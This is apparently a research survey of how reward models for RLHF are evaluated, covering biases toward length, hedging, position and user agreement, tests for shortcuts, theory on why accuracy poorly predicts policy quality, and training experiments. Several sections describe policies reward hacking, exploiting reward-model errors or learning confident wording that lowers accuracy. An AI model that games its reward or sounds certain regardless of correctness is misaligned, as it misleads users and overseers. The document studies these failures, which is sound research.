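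Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a wordier version of the correct one of about 477. A model that judges answers by correctness should prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era, did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths but usually picked the correct answer when it was wordy. Several of the newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

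### Hedging, position, agreement and style

Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When only the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it is right.

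The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affected the scores of every model, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions.

Agreement with the user had a larger effect. The researchers selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models favoured the suggested answer between 24% and 63% of the time. One of the strongest models in the study did so 58% of the time, so a high benchmark rank does not rule out this bias.

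To study writing style, Fein and colleagues measured how closely 4,800 responses by 24 language models resembled the typical writing of one of ten other models. They did this by comparing each response's probability under that model with its probability under the other nine. The reward models' scores correlated only weakly with this resemblance, at about 0.1 on average. For individual language models the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward models ranked responses. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since some language models write better responses than others. The PRISM results have the same ambiguity, because users did prefer some of the 21 models to others.

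### Tests for shortcuts

The simplest test is a length-only baseline, which needs no training and measures how often the chosen response is the longer one. If the result is close to 50%, length can't explain much of a reward model's accuracy on that dataset, unless people prefer long responses to some prompts and short ones to others. If the baseline scores 80% and the reward model 82%, the model may have learned little besides length. Singhal and colleagues' reward model was 6 points above its baseline on WebGPT and 17 points above on RLCD. A small classifier trained on length alone is a stricter baseline, because it can also learn a curved relationship between length and preference, like the one Zhao and colleagues found.

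Another baseline is a classifier trained on the same pairs as the reward model, but shown only the two responses and not the prompt. Suppose it scores 68% and the reward model scores 70%. Nearly all of the reward model's accuracy could then come from properties that don't depend on the question, such as fluency, formatting or tone. Relying on such properties can be legitimate, because a garbled response is bad whatever the prompt. But such a validation set hardly tests whether the reward model can tell a relevant answer from an irrelevant one. A large gap is better evidence that the model uses the prompt. This baseline would stay at 50% on RMGAP, where the right choice depends on the prompt.

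A suitable baseline for source models always picks the response from the language model with the higher win rate in the training data. If a dataset doesn't record which model wrote each response, developers can train a classifier to identify the model, using responses whose source they know. If the classifier fails on new responses, they probably contain no obvious features that identify their source. If it succeeds, the reward model could use the same features, although this alone doesn't show that it does.

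A more direct check is to measure accuracy separately on pairs whose responses both come from the same language model, because the source can't reveal the label there. A reward model that scores 85% on mixed pairs and 58% on same-source pairs will probably be much less useful in RLHF than its overall accuracy suggests, although some drop is normal because same-source pairs are harder. Verhoeven and colleagues also recommend holding out whole language models or groups of users.

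Baselines show what a reward model could have learned from a dataset. To see whether it relies on a cue, developers can measure accuracy on pairs where the cue points to the wrong response. Zhao and colleagues did this for length with reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They had about 5,000 test pairs, and the chosen response was longer in 58% of them:

| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer |
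|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen, length bias reduced | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma, standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma, length bias reduced | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The standard Gemma model had an unremarkable overall accuracy of 66.4%, but it did worse than chance on pairs where the rejected response was longer. Reducing its length bias raised its accuracy on those pairs by 19 points, but its overall accuracy by only 1 point. The labelers preferred the longer response in 58% of all pairs, while the standard models preferred it in roughly 65% (Qwen) and 69% (Gemma).

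The most informative test is to edit a response so that only the cue changes, then score both versions. The hedging experiment comes close to this, since its two versions contain the same answer and differ in one phrase. If changing only the cue changes the score, the cue caused the difference. Comparing naturally different responses cannot establish this. An edit that moves the score by a tenth of the usual gap between chosen and rejected responses will rarely change which response scores higher, while one that moves it by twice the gap usually will.

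Some cues are hard to change without changing something else. Fein and colleagues had a language model rewrite the correct mathematics answers at almost three times their length, which could also have made them more repetitive, harder to follow or occasionally wrong. A lower score for the wordy version may be partly deserved. Developers can limit this problem by having people check a sample of the edits, or by testing both adding and removing the cue. If a model penalises added padding but doesn't reward its removal, something other than length is probably affecting the scores.

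### When the cue is part of what people prefer

A reward model that favours long responses may accurately reflect what people prefer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that readers often want detail and that detailed answers tend to be longer, so the ideal correlation between length and reward may not be zero. Users also sometimes ask for a long answer. Favouring compliance is even easier to justify, since most people who ask for a recipe would rather get one than be refused.

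Low accuracy on pairs where the cue favors the rejected response doesn't prove a fault either. Suppose that in every pair 58% of labelers prefer the longer response and the rest prefer the shorter one, because they differ in how much detail they like. The best possible predictor then always picks the longer response. It scores 100% when the chosen response is longer, 0% when the rejected one is, and 58% overall. So a reward model that picks the longer response more often than labelers do isn't necessarily faulty. Real pairs vary much more than this, and better predictions were possible on Zhao and colleagues' pairs, since their corrected models gained 9 and 19 points where the rejected response was longer and lost almost no overall accuracy.

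A cue is a shortcut rather than a preference if it still affects the score when it shouldn't. For example, a reward model shouldn't favor three paragraphs when the user asked for one word, or a confident wrong answer to a sum over a hesitant wrong one. The mathematics test works because correctness doesn't depend on taste. For open-ended questions, developers have to ask people, which they can do by showing labelers the original and edited responses and comparing their choices with the reward model's. If 60% of labelers prefer the longer version for some kind of prompt, and the reward model's score margin also implies a 60% preference, the correlation with length accurately describes the labelers' taste.

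### What reducing a shortcut does to accuracy

Removing a shortcut can lower validation accuracy even if it improves the reward model. In the invented example, accuracy is 4 points lower for model B than for model A because the shortcut helps predict the validation labels. In practice, the size of the drop depends on how the shortcut is removed and what else the model has learned.

Singhal and colleagues tried two changes to the training data. Balancing removes pairs until the chosen response is shorter as often as it is longer, and by similar amounts. Random pairing adds pairs in which a rejected response to the right prompt is labelled better than a chosen response to a different prompt, which trains the model to account for relevance.

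| Dataset | Training data | Correlation between length and score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Original | 0.72 | 61.5% |
| | Balanced | −0.13 | 52.6% |
| | Random pairs added | 0.35 | 62.5% |
| Stack | Original | 0.55 | 70% |
| | Balanced | −0.09 | 61.9% |
| | Random pairs added | 0.37 | 72.6% |
| RLCD | Original | 0.67 | 80% |
| | Balanced | 0.62 | 73.1% |
| | Random pairs added | 0.43 | 80% |

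Balancing lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points. The WebGPT model's accuracy fell almost to chance, so it had probably learned little besides length, though balancing also left it with less training data. Random pairing reduced the correlation without reducing accuracy, but never removed it completely.

These accuracies were poor predictors of the quality of the policies trained on the rewards. On Stack, the balanced reward model was 8 points less accurate than the standard one, yet its policy won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy and wrote much shorter responses. On RLCD, random pairing left accuracy at 80%, but the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons.

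Zhao and colleagues change the training objective instead. They alternate between training the small network that predicts scores from length and training the reward model to order pairs correctly while keeping its scores uncorrelated with those predictions. This changed overall accuracy by less than a point for both of their reward models. They also used GPT-4 to compare responses selected by best-of-8 sampling with those of the starting model. For Qwen, the selected responses had a length-adjusted win rate of 72.6% with the new objective and 68.3% with the standard reward model. For Gemma, the rates were 66.7% and 62.9%.

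Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They collect the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers from which it calculates its score, for wordy and concise versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p that represents wordiness. For any new response with activations h, they remove the part that lies along this direction and calculate the score from what is left:

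h_new = h − (p · h)p.

The same procedure works for hedging and, in most of the models, for position. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, averaged over the five reward models, was 70.1% before any removal. It fell to 69.3% after removing either the length or the position direction, stayed at 70.1% after removing the hedging direction, and was 69.3% with all three removed. Fein and colleagues report that the losses are significantly smaller than 5 points. That is a lenient standard, since about 5 points separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

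The method failed for agreement with the user, because Fein and colleagues could not make the models resist wrong suggestions without also making them less willing to accept correct ones, or causing other problems. They consider source-model style similarly difficult, because it is entangled with the content of the response and probably has no single direction.

All the successful corrections changed accuracy only slightly, but an ineffective correction would do the same, so developers have to repeat the test that revealed the shortcut, preferably on new material. When Fein and colleagues took the length direction derived from the mathematics answers and applied it to RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model. For one of the newer models, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected for a model that had been penalising wordy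 answers.

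## What theory shows accuracy leaves undetermined

In one of Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a reward model that was 8 points less accurate than another trained a better policy. In theory, this can happen because accuracy determines how much a policy can gain only if the reward model's errors are of one simple kind. Accuracy also doesn't reflect the size of score differences, the policy being trained, or the responses that policy will write later in training.

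### Random errors

In the simplest model, the score of a response is its gold reward plus random noise. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, assume that the two are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_g² for the gold reward and σ_z² for the noise. A fixed share of any gain in score is then a gain in gold reward:

d = σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_z²).

If d is 0.5 and optimisation raises the average score by 2 points, the gold reward rises by 1 point and the other point is favourable noise.

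The same variances determine accuracy. For two responses drawn at random, the gap in gold reward and the gap in score are both normally distributed, and their correlation is √d. The reward model orders the pair correctly when the gaps have the same sign. Wen and colleagues write this probability as an integral and solve it numerically, but it has a closed form, which is this report's own simplification:

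accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π.

| Accuracy against noise-free rankings | Share of score gain that is real (d) | Best-of-n gain, relative to choosing by gold reward (√d) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 31% |
| 65% | 0.21 | 45% |
| 70% | 0.35 | 59% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 71% |
| 80% | 0.65 | 81% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 95% |

The last column follows from the same assumptions. Best-of-n sampling raises the reward model's score by a number of standard deviations that depends only on n, and gold reward rises by √d times that number of standard deviations.

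If the model held, accuracy would be an excellent guide, and raising it from 65% to 75% would more than double d. But the table assumes error-free labels, so a reward model that agrees with 75% of noisy human labels probably has a d above 0.5. It also assumes that both responses in a pair are random draws from the same policy. A benchmark that pairs good responses with much worse ones gives a higher accuracy for the same d.

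### Errors that optimisation exploits

With random noise, the gold reward never falls while the score is rising, but Wen and colleagues found that it can fall in practice. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. In best-of-n sampling with up to 1,280 responses, some combinations were far from the predicted curve. The gold reward hardly fell as n grew when it came from the model trained without flipped labels, but it dropped noticeably under nearly all the other reward models when it came from a model trained with 15% of labels flipped. Some combinations in these two groups nevertheless had similar accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect that errors other than random noise are responsible for the drop.

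A reward model's errors can depend on the response. If the model overrates length, and padding makes long responses worse, raising the score beyond some point lowers quality.

Errors can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. An extremely high score is then almost always due to error alone, whereas with normal errors it probably reflects both a good response and a favourable error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of the gold reward and have sufficiently heavier tails, responses scoring above a very high threshold are on average no better than ordinary ones. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, the average gold reward of these responses grows without limit as the threshold rises.

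The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't solve the problem. It is based on the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. Suppose the starting policy produces a response with a score of 1 million once in a trillion attempts. A new policy that does so once in 10,000 attempts, but otherwise behaves the same, has an average score about 100 points higher. Its KL divergence is only about 0.002, and its responses are almost exactly as good as before. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed scores always allow such policies, though training may not find them.

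Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two public reward models. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, one model's scores were roughly normal, although its scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for text that would fool the model found a string scoring about 1.9 points above average. Using that string 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13. Light tails alone don't guarantee safety, because the proof also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably are not.

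Even without extreme scores, rare errors can matter far more in optimisation than in validation. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to one bad response in every 1,000 the policy writes, and orders all other responses correctly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so accuracy is at least 99.8%. Best-of-16 sampling returns one of these bad responses 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 sampling 63% of the time.

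Accuracy averages over fixed pairs, but policy gradient training changes the responses that the reward model has to score. Updates make overrated responses more common, so pairs collected from the starting policy become less and less representative of the current policy's responses (distribution shift). *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a related proof by Fluri and colleagues that limiting a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret, which is the gap in gold reward between the trained policy and the best achievable one.

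### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model that orders every pair correctly can still be a poor teacher in policy gradient training. In a simplified policy with one adjustable parameter per response, each update changes that parameter in proportion to

(probability of the response) × (its score − the policy's average score).

If all the likely responses to a prompt have nearly the same score, every update is close to zero. Reward variance is the variance of the scores across the policy's responses to a prompt, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses.

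Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

This holds for both the reward model's score and the gold reward. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small at the start of training, and the proof shows that it also prevents the gradient from growing quickly later.

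An invented example with three possible responses shows how accuracy and speed can come apart:

| Response | Gold reward | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| Terrible | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Model A orders all three pairs correctly, while model B gets one wrong, for an accuracy of 67%. Suppose the policy writes the good and fair responses equally often and the terrible one almost never. Model A separates the two likely responses by 0.02 points and model B separates them by 2, so model A's reward variance is about 10,000 times smaller. The theorem's minimum time is about 22 times as long for model A. With no KL penalty, the simplified policy actually takes 100 times as long to learn from model A as from model B.

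A weaker policy might write the fair and terrible responses equally often and the good one almost never. Model A separates the two likely responses by 1.98 points, so training with it quickly shifts this policy toward the fair one. Training with Model B initially shifts it toward the terrible one. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the best reward model for one starting policy can make training arbitrarily slow for another. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single rank for all policies can't reflect this.

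Multiplying model A's scores by 100 would restore its speed, but this is equivalent to raising the learning rate a hundredfold and weakening any KL penalty by the same factor. Razin and colleagues therefore put reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances.

They also prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model improves the policy arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate one improves it quickly. The inaccurate model gives one excellent response a far higher score than all others and can rank the rest in reverse order. It is then right only on pairs containing that response, which are a tiny share of all pairs, so its accuracy is close to zero.

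All the theorems assume exact gradients and an extremely small learning rate. The minimum time result applies to ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, but the comparisons between reward models assume a separate parameter for each response. The problem is specific to policy gradient training. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

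To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback prompts, with an existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's responses and UltraFeedback's responses, labelled by the gold reward. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between gold rewards without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
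|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between its scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Accuracy still mattered in longer training, where the gold reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

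After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain than either alone, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy often had a negative correlation because they included a perfectly accurate model with deliberately low variance, and that other sets of models can give a different result.

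The table also shows why the source of the validation pairs matters. A developer who considered only UltraFeedback accuracy would choose the last of the five trained models, at 76.2%, although it had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses and the lowest variance. In these experiments, reward models with that combination of accuracies trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching gain in gold reward.

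In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies, and the best reward model differed between policies. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4%, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not in the gold reward. High reward variance speeds up a policy's learning even when the reward is inaccurate.

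### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that errors can have very different effects on policy gradient training:

| Error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to write the bad response |
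| A bad response that the policy often writes gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can stall at that response |
| A response gets the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Benign, unless it is the best response |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets the wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre response that the policy writes more often than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy reaches the best response sooner |

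An example from Shang and colleagues explains the last row. The best response has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. Suppose the policy starts by writing the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% of the time and a single poor one 69% of the time. These probabilities are invented, and the updates follow the formula above:

| Response | Initial update with correct scores | Initial update if the mediocre response scores −1 |
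|---|---|---|
| Best | +0.014 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | +0.372 | −0.006 |
| Poor | −0.386 | −0.014 |

With correct scores, the mediocre response's parameter grows 26 times as fast as the best one's because the policy produces the mediocre response more often. Once the policy produces it nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best response is then only 0.2 points above average and still very rare, so the policy almost stops improving. With the wrong score, only the best response's parameter grows. The reward model now gives the mediocre and poor responses the same score, which lowers its accuracy from 100% to 67%, yet the policy reaches the best response sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

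The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and responses that share no features. But in a language model, raising the probability of one response also changes the probability of similar ones. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre response need not block progress if it resembles the best response, and that it blocks progress even longer if their features are opposed.

The fourth row of the table of errors is consistent with the earlier example, in which rare overrated responses dominated best-of-1,000 sampling, because the proof that rare errors are harmless applies to a fixed amount of training. For the proof to hold, the overrated responses must be exponentially rarer as training time increases, so a model may not exploit an error in short training that it would exploit in longer training.

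Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on instructions with two requirements, using a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave one point only if both were met. When one requirement was much easier than the other at the start, the policy sometimes learned only the easy one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In some other cases with a similar imbalance, the policy learned both requirements with partial credit, and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

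Their harm-aware accuracy ignores some of the errors that are likely to be benign. For a preference pair, it counts the reward model as correct if

r_rejected < max(r_chosen, V),

where V is the reward model's average score over a sample of the policy's responses to the same prompt. Suppose the chosen response scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. If V is 0.9, the pair counts as correct, because training is unlikely to push the policy towards either response. If V is 0.3, it counts as an error. With several rejected responses, all of them have to score below the larger of the two values.

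Harm-aware accuracy can never be lower than ordinary accuracy, so the two need separate standards. It also does not penalize a reward model for underrating the best response, even though this can be harmful. And if a strong policy's responses all score higher than those in an old benchmark, harm-aware accuracy is 100% no matter how badly the reward model orders the benchmark pairs. In tests by Shang and colleagues, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but still only weakly.

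### Bias corrections that look the same on a fixed test

Accuracy also can't establish whether a correction for a shortcut will improve a policy. A correction for length bias, for example, has at least three possible outcomes:

- Successful mitigation: the policy improves and does not begin to exploit another shortcut.
- Bias substitution: the policy relies more on another shortcut, such as sounding confident, and does not improve.
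- Overcorrection: the policy gets worse without exploiting another shortcut, because the correction removed something useful.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that all three can give identical results on a fixed test set. The proof covers accuracy and every other measure calculated from the same test responses, even if the developers know each response's gold reward. The proof holds the reward model, the correction and the test set fixed and changes only the starting policy.

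A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that quality, length and confidence are normally distributed over the starting policy's responses, and that the score is a weighted sum of them. With a KL penalty of strength β, removing a length weight w changes the average of any other feature in the best achievable policy by

−w × (covariance of that feature with length) / β.

The covariance is positive if longer responses tend to have more of the feature and negative if they have less. The result therefore depends on what long responses are like in the starting policy:

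| Longer responses from the starting policy | Effect of no longer rewarding length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Worse, equally confident | Quality rises, confidence stays the same | Successful mitigation |
| Better, less confident | Quality falls, confidence rises | Bias substitution |
| Better, equally confident | Quality falls, confidence stays the same | Overcorrection |

A test set built from other models' responses doesn't contain these covariances, so adding more of the same pairs wouldn't help.

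Bias substitution also seems to have occurred in an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a strong public reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from its scores, with four runs per setting. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8 points, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The results don't fully separate a shift towards confident wording from the direct effects of writing less, since shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning.

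Published corrections can hide similar problems. Lamparth and colleagues used five reward models to re-test one that adjusts scores for length. Across all responses in one dataset, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter responses, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Best-of-n sampling compares responses to the same prompt, so the correlation over the whole dataset was misleading.

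Developers can distinguish the outcomes by training one policy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, then comparing the quality of the policies' responses and how much each policy relies on other shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are sufficient, which follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. The measurements are hard to obtain because someone still has to judge the quality of new responses and decide which shortcuts to track.

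One paper surveyed 30 published works on bias correction and found that none reported enough to establish that a mitigation had succeeded. It recommends using best-of-n sampling or a short training run with at least two starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as correctness. Even a test that found no problem would cover only the features that the developers measured, since the policy could have begun to exploit one they had not thought of.

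## Experiments that train or select with reward models of known accuracy

Theory shows that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers take several reward models of known accuracy, train a policy or pick responses with each one, and compare the results. In these experiments, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality ranges from below zero to about 0.75. The highest values come from best-of-n sampling with reward models that differ only in how noisy their training labels are.

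### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen and colleagues ran an early controlled test with their ten label-flipped reward models, all built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each reward model took a turn as the gold reward and was paired with each of the other nine, giving 90 combinations. They measured accuracy as the share of RewardBench response pairs that a reward model and the gold reward ordered the same way. The policy started from the same Llama model and answered RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts.

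For each combination, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

share of possible gain = (gain in gold reward from optimising the reward model) / (gain in gold reward from optimising the gold reward itself).

If optimising the gold reward raises it by 2 points and optimising the reward model raises it by 1.2, the share is 60%. Accuracy was related to this share as follows:

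| Measure | Best-of-n | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate model | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the most accurate reward model gave the best policy, 1/2 if it gave the second best, and so on. Choosing at random among nine models would give an average reciprocal rank of 0.31. Picking the most accurate model was therefore much better than guessing, but it often did not give the best policy. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

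They then varied the validation pairs. Splitting RewardBench by category showed whether accuracy on one kind of prompt predicts results on the same kind. The table gives Spearman correlations, with the most predictive other category in brackets:

| Prompts the policy answered | Best-of-n: same category | Best-of-n: best other | Policy gradient: same category | Policy gradient: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
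| Chat | 0.53 | 0.68 (hard chat) | 0.35 | 0.61 (safety) |
| Hard chat | 0.68 | 0.66 (safety) | 0.48 | 0.58 (safety) |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.65 (safety) | 0.53 | 0.46 (safety) |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.34 (hard chat) | 0.15 | 0.31 (safety) |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.71 (hard chat) | 0.53 | 0.52 (hard chat) |

Developers who use best-of-n sampling and care about mathematics should test the reward model on mathematics. In policy gradient training, however, the reward model's accuracy on mathematics barely predicted the policy's results in mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during this training. This does not happen in best-of-n sampling, which handles each prompt separately.

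The wording of the prompts also mattered in policy gradient training. The Spearman correlation weakened as the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite more of the validation prompts while keeping the policy's prompts the same. Rewording made less difference under best-of-n sampling.

The correlation also depended on which responses made up the pairs. The most informative pairs for best-of-n sampling paired a response of middling gold reward with a poor one, while for policy gradient training they paired a very good response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues explain this by how far each method moves the policy. Policy gradient training, which they ran without a KL penalty, pushes the policy towards responses near the top of the range, so the reward model has to order those correctly, which validation pairs with an obviously bad rejected response don't test.

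### Less accurate reward models that gave better policies

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The reward models' binary classification accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. For all three qualities and all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a reward model near the middle of the accuracy range.

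Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but their experiment doesn't establish the cause. They varied accuracy together with the number of training steps, which ranged from 2 to 5,730, so the reward models may also have differed in the scale and spread of their scores. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best language model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one did, which fits the theory of reward variance, but for factuality its rewards were less variable.

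The evaluation is a larger problem. The policies were scored by three further reward models with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely higher than the best reward models under test. A policy could score well by exploiting the errors of evaluators that are wrong on 22% to 30% of cases. The paper also presents its main results as surface plots of the best runs, which makes chance hard to rule out. If ten reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only a tenth of the time. The result justifies testing for a reversal elsewhere, but it doesn't justify choosing a reward model of middling accuracy.

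*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of a reversal because it includes human evaluation. It compared reward models trained on human labels with others trained on labels from a language model, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The language model labeled Reddit summaries under two prompts. One asked which summary was better, while the other described what makes a good summary and asked for reasoning first. The reward model trained on labels from the first prompt agreed with held-out human preferences on 77.9% of pairs, compared with 74.2% for the second. But people preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time.

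The longer prompt had produced slightly better labels, which matched 78.0% of a sample of confident human judgements, against 76.1% for the short prompt. Label quality therefore predicted the order of the policies, while the accuracy of the reward models trained on those labels did not. Lee and colleagues caution that they compared only two policies. Length also explained part of the preference, and adjusting for it reduces the 59% to 55%.

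The same study contains two more reward models for summaries, and the four together show how loosely accuracy and results were connected:

| Source of the training labels | Accuracy on human preferences | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| Large language model, longer prompt | 74.2% | 71%, 67% | 59%, 63% |
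| Large language model, short prompt | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| People | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |

The longer prompt has two values because the study reports two comparisons with the starting model. The values differ by 4 points, which gives a rough idea of how much these win rates vary. Across the table, accuracy rises by 13 points and the length-adjusted win rate hardly changes.

The dialogue experiments gave similar results. For helpfulness, the reward model trained on human labels was 76.0% accurate and the one trained on AI labels 67.8%, yet people liked the two resulting policies about equally. For harmlessness, the accuracies were 72.1% and 69.7%, but raters judged only 76% of the human-label policy's responses harmless, compared with 88% for the AI-label policy. Lee and colleagues point out that the accuracy test favours reward models trained on human labels, because the held-out pairs come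 from the same source as their training data. This could explain why their higher accuracy didn't produce better policies, but it can't explain the reversal between the two prompts, since both of those reward models learned from AI labels.

### Thirteen public reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues took 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores and used each to train four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They ran each combination three times, for 156 runs in total. The prompts came from UltraFeedback. They measured both accuracy and policy quality against a gold reward from ArmoRM, a separate public reward model.

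The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward was below 0.4 for every language model, and negative in some cases. Harm-aware accuracy, which does not count errors that are unlikely to affect training, usually had a higher correlation, but it also stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to generate did not consistently help.

They also calculated what a developer would lose by trusting the measure:

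regret = 100 × (largest gain − gain with the chosen reward model) / largest gain.

If the best of the 13 reward models raises the gold reward by 2 points and the most accurate one raises it by 1.5, the regret is 25. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy typically led to lower regret than choosing by ordinary accuracy.

Shang and colleagues found similar trends when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, used other prompts, replaced ArmoRM with another gold reward, or had a GPT model compare the policies' responses.

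With only 13 reward models, any single correlation is imprecise. A correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, which includes the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for policy gradient training. A true correlation that high is less likely because the correlations were low or negative for four language models, but these aren't four independent tests, since they all used the same 13 reward models.

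The difference probably comes mainly from the reward models. Wen and colleagues flipped labels so that each noisier dataset kept the flips of the cleaner ones and added more. Their ten models therefore differ only in how noisy their training labels were, and the gap in accuracy between two of them measures that difference in noise. Public reward models also differ in their base models, training data, score scales and shortcuts. Two of them can have the same accuracy while one overrates long responses and the other overrates confident ones, and a policy will exploit each differently.

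The choice of gold reward also affects the results. In the experiment with flipped labels, the gold reward had the same architecture as the reward models and nearly the same training data. When one of them overrated a strange response, the gold reward would often have overrated it too, so the response would not have counted as a failure. ArmoRM comes from outside the set of 13 and is less likely to share their errors. Human judges differ from those models even more, so even the correlations with ArmoRM may be optimistic.

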